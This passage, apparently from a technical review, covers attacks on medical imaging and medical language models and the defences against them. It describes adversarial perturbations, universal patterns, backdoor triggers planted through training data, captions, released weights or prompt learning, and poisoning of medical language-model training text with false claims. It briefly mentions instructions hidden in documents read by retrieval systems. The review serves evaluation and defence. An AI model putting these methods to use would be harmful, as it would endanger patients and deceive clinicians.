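*Machine learning derivation of four computable 24-h pediatric sepsis phenotypes* cites criteria under which a useful category should be clinically relevant, biologically plausible, responsive to treatment, reproducible and "nonsynonymous", which presumably means that it isn't a new name for a known group. This last criterion is the opposite of requiring a category to match an existing diagnosis, which would prevent clustering from discovering anything new.

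Researchers can still use existing diagnoses to test a method that groups patients without labels. *The GRACE Cycle* describes groups found in wearable-device data. In the diabetes and Parkinson's cohorts, the groups matched clinical labels and had resampling indices of 0.89 and 0.66, respectively. In the depression cohort, the groups did not match the diagnosis, and the index was 0.46. Three cohorts are too few to establish a rule, but a method that misses a distinction doctors already recognize needs stronger evidence for any new one it proposes.

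The evidence that clustering has discovered real patient groups is strongest when the groups also differ in data the clustering did not use. Lian and colleagues had genetic data for the UK Biobank patients. Average genetic risk of Alzheimer's was 0.58 in the diabetic group and 0.89 to 0.99 in the others, on a scale where healthy controls averaged about zero. The diabetic group's lower risk could mean that diabetes leads to dementia by a different route, or that people with diabetes, who see doctors often, are more likely to be diagnosed with Alzheimer's when their dementia has another cause. The researchers could not check which diagnoses had been confirmed with biological tests.

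A patient group doesn't need a natural gap around it to be a valid category. Blood pressure varies continuously, but doctors treat it above a threshold because trials show that treatment helps there. A developer can defend dividing a continuous range of patients on the same grounds, but then has to justify where the boundary lies. K-means places boundaries without regard to who benefits from treatment.

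### Attacks on clustering

An attacker can tamper with the records from which researchers derive the groups. *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?* (2018) defines poisoning of clustering as tainting the data to make the result as bad as possible. Adding a single record can be enough to spoil the groups. Suppose four patients have the values 0, 1, 10 and 11, and k-means puts 0 and 1 in one group and 10 and 11 in the other. If someone adds a record with the value 100, the best two groups become that record alone and the other four together. A laboratory result accidentally entered in the wrong units could have the same effect.

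An outlier added to the data is easy to spot, but attacks can also alter existing records. *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering* (2020) describes attacks of this kind, and the one in *Sonic* (2024) also limits the size of each change and the number of features it touches. An auditor can look for the influence of altered records by leaving out each hospital or data source in turn and measuring how much the remaining patients' groups change.

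Other attacks target a trained model that sorts new images into fixed groups. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) trained a network to make faint changes to photographs, using only the model's scores for how strongly each image belonged to each group. The changes reduced agreement between the models' groups and the true categories, measured by normalised mutual information, by 84% for one leading model and by 68% for another that its developers had trained to resist attacks. *VLM4Cluster* (2026) reports that language-assisted methods scored higher under attack than image-only methods, but generally lost a similar proportion of their performance.

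Zhou and colleagues planted a backdoor in a model by adding small visible patches to 10% of the unlabelled photographs used to train it. The model sorted clean photographs from the STL-10 collection with 76.5% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 10.4% when the photographs carried a mismatched patch. The patches lowered an unpoisoned model's accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the damage came from training. Stability checks on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor. Further training on clean images, guided by an unpoisoned model, repaired much, but not all, of the damage.

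The attack had practical limits. Each category had its own patch, so the attacker had to know which photographs were in each category, and 10% of RAD-DINO's training set would be about 88,000 films. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Chhabra and colleagues used clinical data, so their figures can't be applied to patient groups.

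## Testing the model against deliberately altered inputs

Someone who can't access the training data may still be able to change the images that a finished model receives. Testers imitate this with adversarial perturbations. Most such attacks aim to change a classifier's prediction. An encoder outputs embeddings instead, and a tester can attack these directly without having a diagnosis for the image or knowing what the hospital uses the embeddings for.

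### An attack that needs no label

The tester sets a limit $\varepsilon$ on how much each pixel may change and looks for the change $\delta$ that moves the embedding furthest from its original place:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \lVert f(x+\delta) - f(x)\rVert^2 \quad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } i.$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a common limit is 4/255, which is four brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

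For a deep network, nobody can calculate exactly which permitted change to an image moves its embedding farthest, so a program searches for it. The program computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the distance between the original and altered embeddings. It changes every pixel slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. At the unaltered image, the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is also zero and the search has to start from a small random change. Without that change, the embedding may stay still and the tester may wrongly conclude that the encoder is robust.

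An attack on a classifier's output instead maximises the error $\ell\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$, so it needs the true label $y$ and some access to the downstream model $g$. It damages only the task that $g$ performs, not the other tasks that share the encoder.

The largest movement isn't always the most harmful. Suppose the permitted changes can move a two-number embedding by (0, 3) or by (0.5, 0), and the pneumothorax flag has weights (1, 0). The label-free attack produces the first movement because it is larger, but this leaves the flag's score unchanged. An attack on the flag produces the second, which changes the score by 0.5. A hospital that has its own classifier should run both attacks.

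### How invisible changes add up

A linear score $\sum_i w_i x_i$ shows why such small changes can matter. The attacker raises each pixel that has a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lowers each pixel that has a negative one. For a film of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in all, with a mean absolute weight of 0.001, the score moves by

$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \frac{4}{255} \times 50{,}176 \times 0.001 \approx 0.79,$$

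though no pixel changes visibly. If this is the flag's score before its conversion to a probability, a film at 60% drops to 41%.

Random noise of the same size as a deliberate alteration barely changes the score, because its effects mostly cancel. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.001, noise with random signs typically moves the score by about 0.0035, 224 times less than the deliberate alteration does. A developer who tests a model only with random noise therefore learns very little about how it would perform under attack.

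The linear case also suggests that one pattern could work on many images. For a linear encoder, $W(x+\delta) - Wx = W\delta$, so adding the same $\delta$ to every film shifts every embedding by the same amount. If every film's score drops by 0.79, the flag misses patients at its usual threshold, but the AUROC doesn't change.

### What the attacker knows

Attackers can have the same levels of access as auditors. An attacker with full knowledge has white-box access to both the encoder and the downstream model. An attacker with partial knowledge usually has access to a public encoder but not to the private downstream model, as with any product built on a published encoder. An attacker with only black-box access can send queries, or can develop the input change on a different model and hope that it transfers.

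### One altered patch on a slide

In *The Butterfly Effect in Pathology*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with partial knowledge. They attacked CHIEF, PRISM and TITAN, three foundation models that cut a slide into patches, compute an embedding for each and combine these into one embedding for the slide. They chose one patch per slide at random, about 0.1% of the slide, and altered it to move the slide's embedding as far as possible. They then gave the resulting embeddings to classifiers for six tasks, with about 300 slides per task. The table gives accuracy on three of the tasks, before the attack and under the most damaging of four search methods.

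| Model | Breast cancer in lymph nodes | Kidney cancer, 3 types | Brain tumour, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | 84.3% → 51.3% | 96.4% → 92.8% | 90.6% → 85.8% |
| PRISM | 95.3% → 45.4% | 90.0% → 44.4% | 89.9% → 28.3% |
| TITAN | 98.3% → 41.8% | 94.5% → 79.1% | 95.9% → 66.6% |

The abstract mentions losses of up to 20%, much less than the 62 points that PRISM lost on brain tumours. The size of the change to the inputs is also uncertain. The paper gives it as 4/255, but the appendix lists identical results for one search method under 16/255. At 4/255, the appendix gives TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes as 50.9% instead of 42.3%.

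The lymph-node results probably reflect false alarms more than missed cancers. About 40% of the slides in that collection contain a tumour, so a model that called every slide cancerous would be right about as often, close to TITAN's result. Liu and colleagues also found that attacks on normal slides succeeded more often than attacks on tumour slides. One suspicious patch is enough to make a slide positive, but hiding a tumour usually means changing the model's reading of many patches.

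Changing more patches did more damage than changing one patch more strongly. With eight altered patches, TITAN's accuracy on kidney cancer fell to 26.8%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, based on a comparison of CHIEF (about 29 million parameters), TITAN (465 million) and PRISM (1.2 billion). But the three models also differ in their training, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause. The figures also don't show the most damage an attacker could do. A search that took one large step often did more damage than searches of 20 small steps, though testers usually find the opposite. Either the longer searches were poorly tuned, or moving the embedding further did not always cause more errors.

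### One pattern for many models

In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) developed a fixed pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Using 900 patches of colorectal tissue and one encoder, UNI2-h, they adjusted the pattern to make each altered patch's embedding as different from the original as possible. This took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. While adjusting the pattern, they hid random parts of it and ignored some of the encoder's internal connections, so that the pattern would not depend on quirks of UNI2-h.

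They then added the pattern to new patches and passed the altered patches to other models. Linear classifiers trained on clean images predicted the tissue type.

| Model | Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Colorectal tissue | 97.4% | 12.3% |
| Virchow2 | Colorectal tissue | 97.2% | 25.5% |
| Prov-GigaPath | Colorectal tissue | 96.4% | 48.7% |
| KimiaNet | Lung and colon tissue | 92.8% | 46.9% |
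| CSCO | Lung and colon tissue | 83.1% | 20.0% |

Guessing among the nine types of colorectal tissue would be correct about 11% of the time. The pattern carried over to different images and to a different kind of network, since KimiaNet and CSCO are convolutional networks and the models in the other three rows are transformers. A random pattern of the same size hardly affected the seven transformer encoders in the study.

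Wang and colleagues think the pattern transfers because all pathology encoders learn to detect cell nuclei. At high contrast, the pattern shows dark spots that look like scattered nuclei.

Patterns made for one image are stronger but don't transfer to other images. When the researchers used labels to design a separate pattern for each patch, accuracy fell to 0% on those patches but stayed at 95.0% on new ones.

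Each pixel could change by up to 20/255, five times the limit in the linear example. The paper describes the altered colorectal patches as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but reports "clear visual perturbations" on patches from TCGA. Accuracy on the TCGA patches fell by 16 to 52 points, depending on the encoder. The preprint, *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025), had reported the drop as about 20% for every encoder.

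The effect on whole slides was smaller. The overall accuracy of SlideChat, an assistant that answers questions about slides, fell from 54.2% to 49.1%, although for this test the researchers had designed the pattern using SlideChat's own image encoder. On one question, whether a breast tumour has oestrogen receptors, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 60.6%.

### Were transformers supposed to be safe?

Four years earlier, in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* (2022), Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues had recommended transformers for their resistance to attacks. They trained a convolutional network and a transformer to distinguish three types of kidney cancer and tested both on 249 patients from another hospital. With changes of up to 0.0015 per pixel, the convolutional network's AUROC fell from 0.960 to 0.429, while the transformer's fell only from 0.958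 to 0.827.

The newer results don't contradict this, because the pattern from Wang and colleagues is about 50 times stronger. When Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues raised their own limit to 0.1, the same attack succeeded on 64% of image tiles for the convolutional network and 61% for the transformer. They considered changes of this size less relevant because people could begin to see them, but they based their estimate of what people can see on one doctor looking at altered versions of three tiles.

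### Chest X-rays and health records

Radiology encoders have been tested less. Mansur and colleagues found that the query-based attack SPSA, even at its strongest setting, did not change the AUROC of any of the three chest encoders, though it lowered I-JEPA's from 0.65 to 0.60. This is weak evidence that the chest encoders are robust, because their AUROC on clean films was only 0.58 to 0.63, already close to the 0.5 expected by chance. An attacker with the weights could also search for harmful alterations far more efficiently. Simply increasing the contrast had a larger effect than SPSA, lowering CheXWorld's AUROC from 0.58 to 0.47.

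Attacks that use full knowledge of the model work well on medical classifiers trained with labels. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026) attacked nine classifiers for chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. Two multi-step methods, with steps of 0.001 to 0.01, reversed the classifiers' answers for 93% to 100% of the images they had classified correctly. According to *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), research on attacks using chest X-rays remains limited and mostly considers attacks that alter pixels directly.

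Health records need a different limit, because a diagnosis code is either present or absent and can't change by 4/255. The tester can limit the number of altered entries and require the result to be medically plausible. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) applied similar limits to a model that chooses which health questions to ask. A second network kept the altered answers plausible, and seven attack methods succeeded in 33.1% to 64.7% of cases. These rates don't apply to models like Comet or Delphi-2M, which take as input event histories much longer than a questionnaire.

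### Could it happen in a hospital?

The 2019 review *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* called adversarial attacks "somewhat theoretical at present", and none of the experiments above documents a real case. Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* that year that medicine offers unusual motives for such attacks because payments depend on diagnoses. *The Threat of Adversarial Attack on a COVID-19 CT Image-Based Deep Learning* gives the example of someone trying to obtain insurance money by altering scans of patients without COVID-19 so that a model reports the disease.

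Insurance fraud seems the most plausible use of an adversarial perturbation, because the clinic that submits the scan can alter it without breaking into any system. An attacker would gain much less from fooling the hospital's pneumothorax flag. A malicious employee who could rewrite files in the image archive could more easily swap two patients' films. The perturbation's particular advantage is that a radiologist who opens the film sees nothing wrong with it.

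Wang and colleagues list the places where someone could alter a pathology image: the scanner, the network, the hospital's archive, a cloud service, and the web portals that patients and clinics use to request second opinions. They also suggest that a manufacturer or distributor could etch a pattern into the glass slides, but did not make such a slide.

The change must also remain in the image until it reaches the encoder. The main attacks by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues used a change of 0.0015. If their scale ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, saving the image in an ordinary file would round the change away, because such files store 256 brightness levels and 0.0015 is less than half the step between levels. X-ray files often store more levels and could preserve it.

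Compression would probably destroy some of the stronger attacks too. When Liu and colleagues added random noise of one brightness step to the attacked patches, TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes rose from 42.8% to 98.5%. JPEG compression often changes pixels by more than one step.

Rescaling also weakens some alterations. A program that shrinks a film from 2,048 pixels across to 224 averages about 84 original pixels into each new one, so changes that vary from pixel to pixel mostly cancel out. But an attacker who knows the final size can change all the pixels in each block by the same amount, and averaging preserves that change. Compression is harder to plan for, but the attacker can account for it when searching for an alteration that works.

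The pattern's position also matters. Wang and colleagues added it to patches already cut to the encoder's input size, and its visible grid lines up with the small tiles into which the encoder divides each patch. Someone altering a whole archived slide would have to predict where the software would later cut it.

A hospital can detect digital tampering, however small the change, if the scanner signs each file and the model's software checks the signature before compressing or rescaling the image. This fails if the attacker controls the scanner or supplies the glass slide. If a detector flags a slide, Wang and colleagues recommend scanning the glass again. A clean second scan suggests tampering with the file. If the second scan also triggers the detector, the laboratory scans a reference slide known to be clean, which shows whether the scanner or the patient's slide is at fault.

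### A benchmark of ordinary disturbances

Most image alterations in a hospital come from staining, focus or file compression rather than an attacker. *REET* (2022) introduced software for testing pathology models against such disturbances. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) used this software to compare twelve pathology foundation models and two older convolutional networks on four collections of image patches. The study applied eleven kinds of disturbance at increasing strength and averaged the AUROC over all strengths.

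| Disturbance | Average AUROC, roughly |
|---|---|
| Noise, brightness, JPEG compression | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Stain and colour | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Blur, rotation, cropping, zoom | 0.8 to 1.0 |

An AUROC below 0.5 is worse than guessing, and random noise would rarely cause that. Scores fall this low because, for each image, the software searches within the limit for the setting that most increases the model's error, using the gradient for pixel noise. The lowest scores therefore come partly from an adversarial attack. To learn how its model performs on ordinary files, a hospital should also test settings drawn at random from the range its scanners and software produce.

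The foundation models generally beat the convolutional networks, but increasing model size beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters helped little. Virchow2 and UNI2 were among the most robust models, yet the fixed pattern from Wang and colleagues lowered the accuracy of both to about 25% or less. Phikon-v2 also ranked near the top, despite having one of the strongest medical-centre signatures. A good result on one of these tests does little to predict results on the others.

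### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, the developer alters training images to make the model misclassify them, then trains the model to classify them correctly. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues measured how much this lowered AUROC on their kidney task.

| Model | Training | Clean images | Weakest attack | Strongest of three attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.429 |
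| Convolutional | Adversarial | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| Transformer | Ordinary | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.827 |
| Transformer | Adversarial | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.906 |

The transformer's AUROC fell by 0.020 on clean images and was also slightly lower under the weakest attack. On a harder task, classifying stomach cancers, the convolutional network's AUROC fell by 0.028 on clean images but was 0.595 instead of zero under the strongest attack.

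Adversarial training protects a network against attacks like those it was trained on. But at a limit of 0.1, far above the training limit, the same attack succeeded on 72% of tiles for the adversarially trained convolutional network, compared with 64% for the ordinary one.

Training only the layers above a frozen encoder takes less computation than retraining the whole model, and Mansur and colleagues repaired I-JEPA this way. But they tested the old and new layers on the same altered films. An attacker would search for new alterations that fool the repaired model, so its AUROC of 0.70 is an upper estimate of its performance under attack.

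### Filters, noise and detectors

Filtering is meant to remove the change before the image reaches the encoder. Wang and colleagues smoothed the altered patches, which restored much of the lost accuracy but blurred detail that pathologists need. They then repeated the attack with the smoothing filter $h$ included, searching for a pattern that shifted the encoder's output $f(h(x+\delta))$. The new pattern worked despite the filter on the encoder used to design it, and also substantially lowered the accuracy of the other encoders.

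They also tested robustness tokens, extra inputs that a developer trains to stabilise an encoder. The tokens barely changed accuracy on clean images. Under attack, they raised UNI2-h's accuracy only from 12.3% to 14.4% and lowered Prov-GigaPath's from 48.7% to 10.0%.

The random noise that Liu and colleagues added is a promising defence because it cost almost nothing on clean slides, but they did not test it against an attacker who expects noise. Such an attacker would look for a change that works on average over many noisy copies:

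$$\max_\delta\ \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\, \lVert f(x+\delta+\eta) - f(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the noise.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska use noise to detect attacks rather than block them. Their program adds noise to an image and flags the image if the model's answer changes a lot. It caught 94.8% of successful attacks on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean images. They say nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method, but they did not try to make one. Their attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer flipped, which left the image close to the model's decision boundary, where a little noise easily flips the answer back. An attacker who continued until the model was confident in the wrong answer might well avoid detection.

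False alarms are a problem even without a clever attacker. If one film in 10,000 is altered, the detector raises about 300 false alarms for each attack it catches. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller network to recognise patterns like their own, with a false alarm rate of 1.3% per patch. It would raise about 65 false alarms on a clean slide of 5,000 patches, so the hospital would have to set a limit for the whole slide.

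### Certified smoothing

The defences so far have only survived the attacks that somebody tried. Certified smoothing gives a guarantee that also holds against an attacker who knows the method. The software makes many copies of a film, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that most copies receive. For a yes-or-no question, if the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning answer's probability is at least $p$, no change shorter than

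$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can reverse the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and the length of a change is $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$.

With noise of 0.25 and a winning share of 99%, $R$ is 0.58. The attack in the linear example is much larger, because a change of 4/255 in each of 50,176 pixels has a length of 3.51. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, the guarantee covers only about two-thirds of a brightness step per pixel. With the same winning share, covering 4/255 would take noise of about 1.5, more than the full range from black to white.

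The loss in accuracy depends on how well the model reads noisy films. In the tests by Mansur and colleagues, noise of 0.50 lowered I-JEPA's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.54 but changed the three chest encoders by at most 0.01. These averages over 14 findings could hide a larger loss for findings that depend on a thin line, such as the edge of a collapsed lung, so a hospital would have to measure pneumothorax separately. Smoothing also takes hundreds or thousands of encoder runs per film. It guarantees only that the answer is stable, so if the smoothed model misses a pneumothorax on the original film, the certificate applies to that wrong answer.

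## How poisoned training data and backdoors enter the model

An adversarial perturbation exploits weaknesses that a trained model already has, but someone who can influence training can add new ones. For example, they could make the model classify any X-ray with a small white square in one corner as healthy. The attacker can do this while the encoder is being trained, after its release, or while a hospital is adapting it.

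| Stage | What the attacker must control | What the hospital would see |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled pretraining data | Some of the films, captions or web pages, but not the training code | The publisher's genuine file, with normal accuracy on clean films |
| Released encoder weights | A copy of the weights and somewhere to publish it | Normal accuracy, and a checksum that doesn't match the original developer's |
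| Adaptation to a task | Labelled films, or the contractor who does the work | An encoder with the right checksum, and usually normal accuracy |

### A trigger in data without labels

An attacker can poison training data that has no labels by choosing which films to paste a square on. In a labelled collection, the attacker could also mark all of those films "healthy", but RAD-DINO's 882,775 training films have no labels to falsify.

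In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues tried this on about 130,000 everyday photographs in 100 categories. They pasted a coloured square on half of the Rottweilers, about 650 images or 0.5% of the collection, and trained encoders on the whole collection without labels. They then trained linear classifiers on clean, labelled photographs. To test the backdoor, they pasted the square on the test photographs and counted how many photographs of other things the classifiers now labelled as Rottweilers.

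| Encoder | Clean training, square shown | Poisoned training, no square | Poisoned training, square shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 25 | 28 | 458 |
| BYOL | 32 | 44 | 966 |

On clean photographs, MoCo v2 was 49.9% accurate with or without the poison, and BYOL was slightly more accurate with it. The test set has 4,950 photographs of other things, so the attack success rates were about 9% and 20%. Those rates are far above the clean encoders' rate, but the square did not change the category assigned to most photographs.

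Saha and colleagues hypothesize that the attack works because the square looks nearly identical in both views of a photograph, so detecting it is an easy way to match them. Since the square appears only in photos of Rottweilers, the encoder can learn to associate it with the breed. Two results fit this explanation. The attack failed when the square was visible in only one of the two views, and it had little effect on two older training methods that don't match views. But those methods reached only about 20% accuracy, so they aren't a practical defense.

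The classifier's training data doesn't contain the square, so the square's effect on the classifier depends on how it changes the encoder's embedding. Suppose the first number of an embedding tracks healthy lung and the second tracks collapse, and the pneumothorax flag has weights (−1, 1). A healthy film at (1, 0) scores −1. If the square adds 2 to the second number, the film moves to (1, 2), or (0.45, 0.89) after scaling to length 1, and its score rises to 0.45. If the square instead adds 2 to a third number that tracks only the square, the scaled embedding is (0.45, 0, 0.89). The flag has no weight on the third number, so the score is −0.45 and the film still counts as healthy. If the square's direction partly overlapped with the direction of collapse, the square would flip some films and not others, as happened with the photographs.

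This attack is a deliberate version of the letter "R" in PadChest. The attacker needs to know which films show the disease, and staff in a radiology department can find that in the reports.

Saha and colleagues' experiment used no medical images, so it can't show how many films this would take for an encoder like RAD-DINO, which also learns partly by matching views. Their 650 images were half of a category and 0.5% of the collection, and any of these three quantities might be the one that matters. Half the pneumothorax films in the PadChest training split mentioned earlier would be 124 films, while 0.5% of RAD-DINO's full training set would be about 4,400.

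### Poisoned captions

When training images are paired with text, an attacker can also supply false captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) trained CLIP-type models on three million captioned web images. They pasted a small checkerboard onto 300 of the images (0.01%) and gave those images captions mentioning a category they had chosen. When they later added the checkerboard to test images, the models assigned that category about half the time. Making a model misclassify one particular image was easier, and worked in 40% of the models they trained with three poisoned pairs.

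The checkerboard made the images' embeddings more similar. Two ordinary images typically had a similarity of about 0.1, while any two images with the checkerboard had a similarity of about 0.78.

Attacks on paired images and captions can fail in a way that attacks on labelled data can't. Training can match a poisoned image with its caption by moving either one's embedding, but only moving the image's embedding plants a backdoor in the image encoder. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, so that moving the embedding of one visual pattern would be simpler than moving those of all the captions. They also found, but could not explain, that a backdoor could work when the model compared images with written phrases yet fail when a linear classifier used the same embeddings. This matters here because the pneumothorax flag is a linear classifier.

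The 2021 result surprised people because earlier attacks on labelled data needed to alter a much larger share of the training set. At those rates, an attacker would have had to alter a million of CLIP's images. Later work has made the attack harder to spot. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target, so checking that captions fit their images does not reveal the attack. In *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), the trigger is in the text, and a search query that contains it returns images from the attacker's category. This could corrupt a tool that searches the archive for similar cases, though it would not affect the pneumothorax flag.

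### False medicine in training text

A language model learns to predict the next word in its training text, so that text supplies both the inputs and the correct answers. Anyone whose web page is crawled for training data can contribute to both.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a poisoning attack on The Pile, a public training dataset. They replaced 0.001% of the tokens, the word fragments a model reads, with AI-written articles containing false medical claims. Models trained on the poisoned data were more likely than clean models to produce harmful medical text, but scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions from across medicine, so few questions are likely to concern the poisoned topics.

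The attack was larger than the percentage suggests. According to the paper's supplement, the larger models were trained on 104.7 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is about a million tokens. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the paper's figures for vaccines as 2,000 malicious articles and a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The articles cost less than $100 per 50,000.

According to the supplement, the team trained its own models, with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters, and had them complete short phrases about a drug or a procedure. NYU Langone, where the work was done, has made the larger claim that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2.

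This attack has no trigger, so it was not a backdoor. Anyone who asks about the topic may get the false answer, which would look to a hospital like an ordinary mistake by the model. For systems that look up documents while answering, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that a more pressing attack is often one that hides instructions in a web page or clinical note the system will read.

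Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on poisoned models: an instruction to follow the best evidence, relevant PubMed abstracts placed before the question, and further training on 16,407 medical questions with answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. However, the instruction and the abstracts were unlikely to help because nobody had trained these models to follow instructions or use supplied text.

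The paper's remedy screens the model's answers without changing the model. GPT-4 breaks an answer into statements with three parts, such as "aspirin", "may treat" and "headache". A program then looks for each statement in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships compiled from PubMed, and flags the answer if a statement is missing. For a denial such as "aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke", the program looks up the positive version and accepts the denial because that version is not in the graph.

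The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. These figures make it look more useful than it would be in practice, because most of the test passages were harmful. Combined with the overall accuracy of 78.1% reported in the supplement, they imply that about 71% of the passages were harmful and that the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. At that rate, a service where 1% of answers were harmful would get about 60 false alarms for every harmful answer caught. When people rather than GPT-4 extracted the statements, the same calculation gives a false alarm rate of about 22%, so many of the false alarms seem to come from GPT-4's extraction.

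### Released encoder weights

Someone who can't reach the training data can download a finished encoder, retrain it and publish the result as an improved version. This needs neither the original data nor any disease labels. In an attack called BadEncoder, the attacker picks a reference image $r$ and retrains the encoder $f$ into a new one, $f'$, so that

$$f'(x) \approx f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad f'(x \oplus t) \approx f(r),$$

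where $x \oplus t$ is any image with the trigger added. Every downstream model $g$ then treats a triggered image much as it would treat the reference. If $r$ is a healthy chest film, a pneumothorax flag and a pneumonia flag built on $f'$ will both call a triggered film healthy, though the attacker knew nothing about either.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) attacked MedCLIP this way in *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*. They focused on released weights because they expect data poisoning to be difficult at large developers, who draw data from many sources and follow set procedures. Abtahi and colleagues, whose hypothetical attackers are mostly hospital staff, would disagree.

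MedCLIP is an unusual target because of how it pairs films with text. Many collections have labelled films but no reports, so MedCLIP uses software to extract disease labels from the reports in other collections. It then treats a film and a report as a match to the extent that their labels agree, even if they come from different patients. Under the strictest definition set out at the start, this is training with labels. Matching by label also magnifies labelling errors. If a batch has 16 reports describing pneumonia and 16 describing healthy patients, a pneumonia film wrongly labelled as healthy loses 16 correct matches and gains 16 wrong ones. In ordinary CLIP training, a wrong caption would affect one match.

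The attack has two steps. The first retrains the image encoder to lower

$$L = -5\,\text{sim}(c, c') + \text{sim}(b, b'),$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are a clean film's embeddings in the original and the altered encoder, and $b$ and $b'$ are the same for a film with the trigger. Clean films stay where they were and triggered films move away. This step uses no labels, and by itself it cut accuracy on triggered films from about 54% to 21%. The second step continues MedCLIP's normal training, but some films get both the trigger and a false label, which directs triggered films to a chosen class.

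The abstract reports that with 0.05% misaligned data, the attack success rate was 99%, the share of triggered test films that the model put in the target class. The 0.05% is almost certainly an error. The paper gives 0.5% in its results and 5% in its conclusion, and its settings list a 0.05 (5%) probability that a film is poisoned. The shortest run, with 500 steps of 32 films, would include about 800 poisoned examples at 5% and eight at 0.05%.

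| Trigger | Test films | Share poisoned | Success, ResNet version | Success, transformer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | COVID-19 | 20% | 99% | 99% |
| Black patch | Pneumonia | 10% and 5% | 63% | 47% |
| Faint pattern over the whole film | COVID-19 | 5% | 99% | 100% |
| Faint pattern over the whole film | Pneumonia | 5% | 99% | 100% |

The pneumonia test set has equal numbers of films with and without the disease. If the count includes films already in the target class, a model that ignored the trigger would score around 50%, so the black patch may have had no effect on the transformer. Accuracy on clean films was 71% to 80%, but the results include no unattacked MedCLIP for comparison, so the claim of unchanged performance is hard to judge.

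Patch-like marks on films poison a dataset only if they are correlated with one kind of label error or one kind of patient, as the "R" in PadChest is. A model learns nothing about a mark from random label errors. Jin and colleagues therefore go too far in suggesting that many medical datasets are already "intrinsically" poisoned because films carry such marks and labels contain errors.

Attackers can also tamper with a language model's weights. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* describes planting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 false facts, and the model kept its performance on other biomedical tasks.

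A tampered file fails the checksum comparison, but so does an honestly fine-tuned one like MAIRA-X's copy of RAD-DINO.

### Adaptation to a task

*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a CLIP-type model, which compares images with written phrases, without changing its encoders. The attack takes place during prompt learning, when a developer replaces the handwritten part of each phrase, such as "a histopathology image of", with a few lists of numbers and adjusts them on a small set of labelled images. The image and text encoders stay frozen, so both still match their published checksums.

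The supposed attacker is a company that a hospital hires to produce a prompt from a few samples. Before returning the prompt, the company adds a trigger to some of the images and relabels them, then adjusts the prompt and the trigger together. The trigger is a patch of 24 by 24 pixels in a corner, plus noise of at most 8/255 per pixel over the whole image.

On a set of colorectal tissue images, poisoning eight of 288 samples gave the attack a success rate above 90%. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 5%, but it is 2.8%. The chest X-ray results below compare BAPLe with BadNets, an older attack that uses a fixed patch. Both were planted through the prompt.

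| Model and films | Clean accuracy, honest prompt | Clean accuracy, BAPLe | Success, BadNets | Success, BAPLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID-19 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 51.0% | 99.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 28.4% | 99.1% |
| BiomedCLIP, COVID-19 | 84.3% | 84.1% | 97.5% | 100% |
| BiomedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 100% | 99.6% |

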